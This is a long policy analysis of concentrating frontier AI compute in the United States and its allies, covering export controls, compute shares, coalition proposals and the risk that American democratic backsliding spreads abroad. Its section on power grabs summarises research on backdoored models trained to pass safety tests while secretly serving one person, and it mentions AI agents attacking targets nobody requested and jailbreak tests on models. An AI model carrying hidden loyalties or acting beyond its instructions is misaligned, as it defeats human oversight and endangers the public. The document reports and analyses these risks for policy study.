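# Concentrating AI compute in US-led allies, and how far the safety case depends on American politics

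## Frontier compute, export controls and democratic backsliding

Training and running the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips at a time, wired together in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. These chips and data centres are called frontier compute. The United States has most of it, and since 2022 it has used export controls (rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign persons) to keep the best chips out of China. Many people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI support that policy because they think the world is safer if frontier compute stays with the United States and its allies. This argument, the concentration case, depends on a premise about politics as well as one about technology. The political premise is that the leading state, the country with the most frontier compute and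 the legal power to direct it, will remain a liberal democracy whose courts and legislature can restrain its president, and whose policy stays stable long enough for other countries to plan around it.

### Why governments reach for compute

An AI model is the product of compute, data and algorithms. Governments have tried to control all three, but have had some success only with compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of why.

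Part of the answer is that models improve fairly predictably as developers spend more computation on training them, a regularity researchers call scaling laws. The computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing some 350 million times in 13 years. The rest of the answer lies in four physical and commercial properties of the hardware.

Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building that needs permits, a grid connection and sometimes several football fields of land. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can cut its power or its network link, and two users cannot run the same capacity at the same moment. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because a published paper is easy to copy. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption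 algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also easy to measure, because an inspector can count chips and read their speed off a specification sheet. Very few firms make the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Compute is still an imperfect means of controlling AI. A state can hide a data centre underground, and an inspector who finds it still does not know which models run inside. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability. If they also learn to spread training over many small sites, detection will become even harder.

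Most AI compute is used to run models rather than train them, so a government that controls compute can interrupt services that people already depend on. Because chips are excludable, Washington can deny them to an ally as well as to a hostile army. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the centralisation of power among the drawbacks of restricting access.

### Who has it: location, ownership and legal reach

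Published shares of world compute differ by a good deal, mostly because they measure different things.

The most recent estimate by location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), puts 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, used customs records to work out where chips ended up. This method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as a news report on the release explained (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18 per cent, but its chips are weaker on average.

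An older estimate by location, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, still circulates widely. It gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent as of May 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who built the list of known clusters behind the estimate, say in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because China discloses little. The American share is consistent with the customs data but China's is not, so the newer number is the better one to use.

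No one else has a comparable share of AI compute. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the European Union's share below 5 per cent in 2025. According to a count of public cloud regions reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, only 33 countries had any regions with AI chips, and only 24 had any with chips suited to training.

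Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to some 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, but that count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million, so the smuggled chips would lift the Chinese share from 5 to roughly 8 per cent and close most of the gap between the two Chinese figures.

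The compute lead is the ratio between the compute available to one country's developers and that available to a rival's. These numbers put it at about seven to one in America's favour by location, and nearer fourteen to one by recorded ownership. Neither figure quite measures the lead, because developers rent compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Chinese firms also rent capacity in data centres outside China, which counts of Chinese-owned chips leave out.

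For a question about political control, legal reach may be the most telling measure, and it is also the least certain. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and it can claim jurisdiction over its own nationals, companies included, wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but 48 per cent by investment value. They then took an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity (the very large data centres of the biggest cloud and internet companies) stands on American soil, let it stand for world capacity as a whole, and added the American-run part of the remainder:

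0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The US government may have some legal claim over about 76 per cent of world capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, American operators held 56 per cent of the value, which brings the total share under a possible US claim to about 80 per cent.

The inputs are rough because the data stop in 2024, they measure investment rather than computing power, and more than a third of that investment had no identifiable operator. The 54 per cent figure is also low for AI in particular. Replacing it with Epoch's 72 per cent, while keeping the AI figure for operators, gives about 88 per cent, or 82 if one assumes that no American firm operates anything in China. A legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues stress that the result depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and what the host government does. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply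 chain country report*, similarly distinguish between having a firm's headquarters or factories and being able to direct them. Still, if a European government builds a data centre at home and hires an American company to run it, the chips remain within American legal reach.

### How American export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it.

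The Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. Advanced AI chips have had their own entry since October 2022, with thresholds for processing performance that the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened a year later. If an item's listing and destination together mean it needs a licence, the exporter applies for one, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Their published review policy varies by country, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

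The Entity List instead names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom nobody may supply specified American items without a licence. The specified items often include ordinary ones that would otherwise need no licence. The US added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in May 2019.

Huawei's listing did not stop a factory in Taiwan from making its chips, since a chip made in Taiwan was not an American good. The foreign direct product rule closed this gap by applying American export controls to foreign-made items that pass two tests. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it must be headed for a country, company or use that the rule names. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American tools or design software, so practically every advanced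 chip passes the first test, and Washington chooses which countries, companies and uses meet the second. The Commerce Department applied a version of the rule to Huawei in May 2020, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September. In October 2022 the department wrote another version for advanced chips bound for China.

The executive branch can also impose export controls without publishing a rule. It can send a single company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for certain products or customers, effective on receipt. Nvidia learned from such a letter in August 2022 that it could no longer sell its best chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before the public rule appeared.

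Export controls have limits in practice. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Licence requirements also apply mainly at the point of sale and do much less to control chips already in foreign data centres. That is why Richardson and colleagues rank American operators abroad as Washington's second most far-reaching lever, after export controls. They found American-designed processors in every AI project where they could identify the processors, so export controls still have a long reach.

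### Backsliding, and two things that resemble it

Political scientists use "democratic backsliding" for the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures, press or civil liberties by those who hold office. Nancy Bermeo's article *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the usual starting point, defines it as the state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy. Under this definition, public distrust and bitter polarisation may make backsliding more likely, but neither counts as backsliding on its own. *Unwelcome Change* (2018), by David Waldner and Ellen Lust, defines it more broadly as a decline in the democratic qualities of any regime, so an autocracy can backslide too. The narrower definition is more useful here because the worry about compute is about what officeholders do.

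Bermeo's main finding was that the typical method of backsliding had changed. Open coups became rarer after the Cold War, as did self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes more power, as Alberto Fujimori did when he closed Peru's Congress in 1992. Executive aggrandizement, in which an elected executive removes the checks on its own power one by one, became more common. It usually happens through legal channels such as a friendly legislature, a referendum or new appointments to the courts. Because no single step looks like the end of democracy, opponents at home find it hard to rally against any of them, and foreign governments find it hard to tell when a promise made under the old system can no longer be relied on.

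The debate about compute tends to run this together with two other things.

Executive power can grow without democratic backsliding. A legislature can give a president wide discretion, and the president can use it lawfully, while the courts stay independent and elections stay fair. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed licences before it could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Whether or not the order was wise, it need not mean that American democracy had weakened. It does expose a single point of failure in a compute arrangement, because one office can cut off every partner within days and the partners may have no legal grounds to object.

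Weakened institutions pose a different risk. After 2010, Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority to change how parliament nominated constitutional judges, narrow the court's jurisdiction and then enlarge the bench, until the party had chosen most of the judges who reviewed the government's laws. If something similar happened in the leading state, chip exports to allies might continue unchanged, but no one could stop the executive from using frontier compute against domestic opponents, or enforce a contract or statute that protected a foreign customer. This is also the route to lock-in, a political outcome that becomes very hard to reverse, in this case because AI protects whoever holds power.

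Another problem is policy volatility, meaning large, fast reversals that even a healthy democracy can produce by changing its government. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. No institution failed, but a data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and a partner who cannot predict next year's rules will delay, overpay for alternatives or buy from someone else. The damage to investment and trust builds up even if each decision is defensible.

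Policy volatility, executive discretion and democratic backsliding can reinforce one another. Executive discretion makes policy more volatile, because a new president can cancel whatever the last one ordered without Congress. It also gives more tools to a leader who wants to expand their own power. Long contracts and binding statutes help a good deal against volatility and somewhat against executive discretion. They help much less once the courts that would enforce them have lost their independence, which is when allies would need them most.

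### The question and the rival answers

How much of the concentration case survives, then, if American politics is less dependable than its supporters assume?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies that lead in compute have a chance to make powerful AI safe and liberal, while authoritarian governments would use it for repression and be more likely to hide their failures. People who doubt this premise offer four responses. Some accept that the United States may backslide but still want it to keep the lead, as a lesser evil than China. Others would spread frontier compute across different political systems, so that one government's decline could not decide the outcome for everyone. A third response, popular among middle powers (states such as Japan, Germany, Canada or South Korea, which have economic or technical weight but do not lead in frontier AI), is for allies to build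 sovereign compute, which they can keep running without another government's permission. The fourth is for allies that control some of the chokepoints in chipmaking (steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers can cut others off) to use that control to restrain Washington.

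## The case for keeping frontier compute with the United States and its allies

The best-known political argument for the export controls of October 2022 came two years later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use its military advantage and an offer to share the benefits of AI to win other countries over. Anthropic's later proposals build on this plan, and think tanks have developed similar plans of their own.

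The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives a less favourable history, in which people who worried in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI came to worry about China in particular, and this narrower concern led to the sweeping controls of October 2022. This history helps to explain why the case for concentration combines four arguments. Three of them would support concentrating frontier compute almost regardless of who held it: a large lead buys time for safety work, a small number of developers is easier to regulate, and models are less likely to be stolen if few sites hold them. The fourth does depend on who holds the compute, because it claims that democracies are safer custodians of powerful AI than autocracies.

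### The size of the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, so China cannot match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese developers trail by only a few months and compensate by adopting AI faster in the economy and the army and by selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic estimated that the American lead was several months or more at the time of writing.

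Estimates of chip production are much more lopsided than that. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, not counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Another study it cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips in 2025 at 1 to 4 per cent of America's.

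China's installed compute is a larger fraction of America's than its chip production is. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the fraction is about a seventh, while the older count of clusters used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts it at nearly a fifth. Foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally or smuggled in presumably explain much of the gap between what China makes and what it has. If so, Chinese factories supply a fairly small share of the country's compute, and American decisions about exports and enforcement determine a good part of the rest.

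Anthropic expects a compute lead to grow into a wider lead in AI. Developers with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more efficient methods, and they can use their best models to help build the next ones. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let it close the gap.

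Yet China has stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the compute. Anthropic blames two workarounds. The first is smuggling chips, or renting restricted ones in Southeast Asian data centres, where export controls do not apply. The second is distillation, in which Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company, collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. Closing these workarounds could produce the long lead that Anthropic wants if they explain most of China's progress, but will achieve less if the skill of Chinese researchers explains more of it. Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and it does not derive the figure from the compute ratio.

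### Time for safety work

When two rivals are closely matched, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to pass rules that might slow their own side. Anthropic and the Carnegie paper argue that a clear lead reduces this pressure.

In September 2026, Amodei put more weight on the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow down. He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees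 have, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

The proposal depends on holding China back. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because after that Chinese projects would overtake them. He wants a year or two for alignment, which is about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes to have by 2028 and probably longer than the one it described in May. Every restricted chip that reaches China shortens the time available. That is why an essay about slowing down also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

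In November, Amodei (2026) again supported both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backed three chip-control bills and argued that America's advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

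Supporters count on the same lead for conflicting purposes. In the better future Anthropic describes, an "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. But if American companies use up a two-year lead by slowing down for two years, they no longer have an advantage to deter anyone. They could use only part of the lead, but then they would have less than the year or two that Amodei thinks alignment needs. Having a lead also doesn't force anyone to slow down, and a government that values it for military reasons may be reluctant to give up any of it.

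Others doubt that the lead could ever be long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Using its model, the group estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. On this view, a compute lead is still useful as a fallback but cannot ensure safety by itself.

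Holding China back may also make an agreement harder to reach. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei accepts that Chinese cooperation will eventually be needed while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Bauschard adds that if Chinese leaders saw an American breakthrough approaching, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

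Anthropic takes the opposite view, that Beijing will engage most productively when the United States is far ahead. There is little evidence for this so far. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while export controls remained in force, so Beijing will evidently accept some cooperation on those terms. But sharing news of accidents is much easier to agree on than slowing AI development.

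### Fewer developers to regulate

In the better future Anthropic describes, the few companies leading the field are all American. Congress could then write binding rules for every frontier developer without first having to persuade a rival government or verify what that country's companies were doing.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggested rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. Qualified outside testers would examine any system trained with more than a set amount of compute for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a system that failed. A coalition could then extend compatible rules to its other members, so that companies wouldn't have to satisfy a different regulator in each country.

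This is a good argument for having few frontier developers, provided that everyone else stays well behind. Chinese companies have often released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Anthropic points out that users can remove the safeguards. If such models are only a few months behind, strict US rules on frontier models would address little of the danger. Regulation by one country can therefore achieve what its supporters expect only if the compute lead is large.

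A government also won't regulate AI developers just because there are few of them. By November 2026 there were already few leading American companies, and Amodei was still offering "an early outline" of possible federal legislation.

### Democracies as custodians

The political case for concentrating compute rests mostly on the claim that democracies will handle powerful AI better. Autocrats have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and fight for them, and some of those people may refuse. Anthropic warns that AI could do this work instead, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe two other limits on autocracy that AI might weaken by automating civilian and military work. A growing economy needs skilled workers,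 who may demand political rights, and an effective army can become a rival centre of power.

The Carnegie paper also predicts that autocracies will have more accidents. It cites Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea, where central planners set the targets and officials were afraid to report bad news. The analogy is reasonable, since a laboratory that hides a dangerous result from its superiors is a hazard, but two Soviet disasters do not show how often such failures happen under different kinds of government.

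Anthropic notes that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published any results from safety evaluations. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, which used a common technique for getting round models' safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

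The gap is large, but it is between companies and at one point in time. Much of American developers' safety work is voluntary, so commercial pressure could change it even if the political system stayed the same. The incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown involved American companies, and he acknowledged milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan also quotes, notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That is a reason to check the company's evidence, but not to dismiss it.

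It is harder to show that a repressive China with better AI would endanger people elsewhere. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. This objection is correct but incomplete. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese government of hacking foreign companies and agencies and of exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats, both of which affect people outside China.

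Amodei's larger fear is that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep pace, but he thinks Amodei leaves out the steps between a better model and military domination. To field a fleet of drones, an army needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units as well as a model. Bauschard would ask which capability one side had, whether the other could counter it, and how long the gap would last, none of which can be determined from a lead of months on general benchmarks.

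Any government, not only China's, could benefit from automated enforcers. In his June essay, Amodei worries that an automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he proposes safeguards for the United States too. The restraints that stop its leaders from using AI this way are therefore what make a democracy a safer custodian of compute. A country's democratic record is evidence that it has such restraints, but they can weaken while its lead in compute stays the same.

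### Guarding model weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. If fewer companies and buildings hold a copy, thieves have fewer employees to bribe and fewer networks to break into.

This is the least developed of the four arguments. Amodei says every advanced developer has a duty to protect its model weights through strong security standards, regular attempts to break into its own systems, and government help. He does not connect this duty to the number of sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that allies with preferential access to chips could commit to shared standards for data-centre security, so they seem to think several countries can host frontier systems safely.

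Concentrating compute probably helps most while a company is training a model. Once the company sells the model around the world, customers may want it to run nearby, for speed or because local law requires it, so the number of copies rises. Keeping everything in a few places also makes those places better targets. Competitors can also distill a model through ordinary-looking accounts without stealing a file. Denying chips to a thief may do more than reducing the number of sites, since running a stolen model for millions of users takes a great deal of compute.

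### What a coalition would look like

The United States already has most of the world's frontier compute, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it needs partners because it cannot build enough alone. Electricity is in short supply, local opposition to data centres is growing, and foreign customers will want capacity closer to home. The United States, its main allies and India together generate almost three times as much electricity as the United States does by itself. Allies also make much of the equipment needed to produce advanced chips.

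The Carnegie paper models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an American site more than $500 million, or over 5 per cent of its lifetime value. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less. The paper therefore recommends that allies speed up permits and grid connections rather than pay subsidies. The aim is for democracies to keep a larger share of what the world builds, not for the world to build faster overall.

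In the model, the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, was the quickest place to build, at about 22 months against 24 in the United States, before any delays from the war with Iran. The paper argues that Washington should work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and their exposure to attack. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. But companies that want fast construction will be drawn there anyway, which complicates the case for concentrating compute among American partners, since not all of them are democracies.

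The Carnegie coalition would be a network with no formal structure. Its members might do safety research together, report incidents in a common format and speed up reviews of one another's investments. The proposal also suggests a more durable version of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme. Closer partners would get better access to chips, and the United States would negotiate the scheme with allies instead of imposing it on them. Phillips-Robins saw the earlier approach firsthand as an adviser to the commerce secretary on emerging technology from 2023 to 2025.

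Amodei proposes something closer to an alliance. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, spread the economic benefits and defend one another against hostile AI. Like-minded democracies would join first, and other countries could follow once they met the coalition's standards. He hopes membership would become so valuable, and exclusion such a disadvantage, that eventually the whole world would want to join.

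### The premises about American politics

Written out in full, the concentration case has six premises:

1. AI will soon bring great military and economic power, and developers need more time to make it safe than a close race would give them.
2. Compute largely determines who leads, and export controls can keep China's share low.
3. The American government will be careful enough to spend part of its lead on safety.
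4. The United States will remain a democracy whose institutions restrain its president.
5. American policy on chips and partners will survive changes of administration.
6. Allies will have a real say in how the United States uses its position.

The last four premises all concern American politics, but the four arguments do not depend on them equally. Carefulness matters most for the safety-time argument and somewhat for regulation. The table shows what happens if premises 4, 5 or 6 fail while the others hold.

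| Argument | American democracy erodes | Policy swings between administrations | Allies have no real say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | Survives if the government stays careful and still hears bad news | Mostly fails, because a lead takes years to build and exported chips do not come back | Survives while allies keep enforcing controls |
| Fewer developers to regulate | Survives, but officeholders may use the rules for their own ends | Weakens, as companies wait for the next reversal | Survives at home and weakens abroad |
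| Democracies as custodians | Fails, except as a comparison with China | Mostly survives | Weakens, because one democracy decides for the rest |
| Guarding model weights | Survives against foreign thieves, but not against the American government | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |

Democratic backsliding in the United States would also weaken the safety argument somewhat, because a careful leader would be less likely to hear about a problem in time. An authoritarian American government could, in principle, be very careful about AI, and it might even order a slowdown more easily than a president who needed Congress. But it would have to learn about dangerous results from engineers and officials with reasons to conceal them, which is the Carnegie paper's explanation of Chernobyl.

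It would also change the effect of regulation, because a power to block dangerous models can also be used to punish a company that displeases the president. Amodei recognises this risk and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but those protections would be only as good as the courts and agencies that applied them.

Supporters can point to a record of continuity in American policy. Anthropic credits "the last three presidential administrations" with restricting China's access to American technology. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, wrote in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) that legislators in both parties recognised the need for an American lead. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole on remote access to chips, although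 the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

The three administrations had only two presidents, and their agreement on the aim has not produced steady policy. Chhabra complained that Biden's government had acted too slowly. The worse future Anthropic describes includes looser controls and licensed sales of American chips to China, so the company does not assume that policy will stay the same. Policy towards partners has been even less steady, and the Biden licensing scheme lasted four months.

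The durability of American democracy gets much less attention. Anthropic lists "resilience", a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval that AI may bring, as one of four fronts of competition with China. It calls resilience important but says it will not focus on it. Yet a lead on the other three fronts, intelligence, adoption and exports, does little to support the custodian argument if the leading country's political system is failing.

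Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' doubts about American reliability "understandable", but argue that American technology, capital and leadership are indispensable. That may well persuade an ally to join, but it does not show that Washington would listen to the ally afterwards, and a partner with no alternative is usually in a weak position to insist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do argue that hosting compute brings influence, and that even a single-digit percentage of world supply could matter if its host could credibly threaten to switch it off, though few American allies have anything like that today.

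### Who would hold the leader to the terms?

To join Amodei's coalition, countries would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. He writes that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

These two terms can coexist for a small member. If such a member used AI to crush its opposition, the other members could stop sending it chips, and it would be free to choose between repression and membership. This threat works because the member needs the coalition's compute more than the coalition needs anything from it.

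Most other members would depend on the United States for chips, and many of their data centres would be American-run. Amodei names no body that would decide whether the United States had broken the terms, and no penalty if it had. The Carnegie network has no formal structure that could make such a decision either. In practice, the terms would bind the United States only through its own courts, legislature and elections. If those institutions failed, the coalition would lose its main protection against American repression.

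The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* would give a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them if necessary. The United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. Such a body could at least rule against the United States without asking American officials to judge themselves. It would still need American consent to inspect American data centres, and a way to enforce rulings against the United States.

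## How concentration could turn American backsliding into a global risk

If only American institutions can hold the United States to the terms of a coalition, every other member has a stake in how well those institutions work. Critics of the concentration case think the stake is enormous. Democratic backsliding usually does most of its harm in the country where it happens. In a country with most of the world's frontier compute, they argue, it could harm everybody. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which runs in five steps:

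1. Advanced AI lets a leader act without the soldiers, officials and analysts whose refusal has stopped past power grabs.
2. Whoever controls the state controls the compute, or can commandeer it.
3. Other countries hold too little compute to balance or deter that leader.
4. The leader can coerce foreigners who depend on American models and cloud services.
5. AI-based control then locks the result in.

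People use this argument to support two different claims. One is that concentration would spread the effects of American backsliding abroad. The other is that concentration makes backsliding more likely. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

### A power grab without accomplices

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. His plan depended on people who could refuse to carry it out, and many of the soldiers held back. Enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

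Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A handful of people could take over even an established democracy if they had AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer networks. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

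A head of state could do much of this openly. Armies and ministries will want AI that follows orders, and a president heads the chain of command. Each replacement of a person with AI may look like a sensible way to save money, but if enough soldiers and civil servants are replaced by AI that obeys the president personally, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order.

The head of an AI company has no such authority and would more likely act in secret. Engineers could train a model to pass every safety test while secretly serving one person, and the model could build the same loyalty into the successors it helped design. An army that bought these models for its drones would be giving the conspirators control of those drones.

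Officials and executives could also keep the most capable system to themselves. They might use it to develop weapons without human staff who could raise the alarm, or to hack into the army's robots. A small number of robots might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the danger is greatest if one AI project is far ahead of its competitors, or if armed forces rely on fully autonomous weapons.

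A coup of this kind needs hardware as well as a capable model. A president who wanted to replace soldiers would have to buy many machines, and Congress would have to pay for them. Executive aggrandizement needs much less, because it is largely legal and clerical work, so AI may help a leader weaken a court well before it can replace soldiers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage from *AI-Enabled Coups* saying that exclusive access to AI could help a leader with strategy, propaganda and "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards". Hadshar warned in an interview with Qureshi that gradual changes like these could also concentrate power without a coup.

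AI systems might also refuse orders. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build superhuman AI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we want soldiers to disobey illegal orders. Developers could build models this way, but a government, as a large customer, could ask for a version that always obeys. Procurement and training decisions that people can still influence will therefore partly determine whether advanced AI removes the need for human accomplices.

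### Getting hold of the compute

A president who controls the government still has to get control of the data centres. Stopping a service takes only a letter, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but to use a model against domestic opponents, a president would need the weights, the machines and engineers willing to run them.

It helps that the compute belongs to several rival firms. If a president captured one of them, opponents could still use comparable systems from the others, which might help judges, journalists and state governments work out what was happening. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

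But the same federal government regulates all these companies, and outsiders may not know which of them is ahead. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. If such a system sped up a company's own research, the company could get far ahead of its rivals before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues warn that power built up this way could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They also mention that governments might absorb or partly nationalise AI companies, which would leave much less rivalry to rely on.

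American federalism divides power as well. States run elections, including those for Congress and the presidency, and have their own courts and police. They also control many of the permits that a new data centre needs. Supporters of an American lead often appeal to the Constitution. Katzke and Futerman quote one, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". Federalism would make it harder to rig a national election from Washington, but it gives states little control over data centres that are already running. The army, the intelligence agencies and export controls are also all federal.

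### Whether anyone outside could push back

No other country could match a hostile American government's stock of AI chips, but it might not need to in order to resist. Sam Winter-Levy, who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper in favour of a compute coalition, and Nikita Lalwani argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically superior state can impose on its adversaries. According to a summary of the interview, a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Such a strike on an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30.

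Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large enough lead could let one power disarm its rivals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could leave other states vulnerable until they had time to adapt. Winter-Levy also told Rodriguez that deterrence does not rule out coercion.

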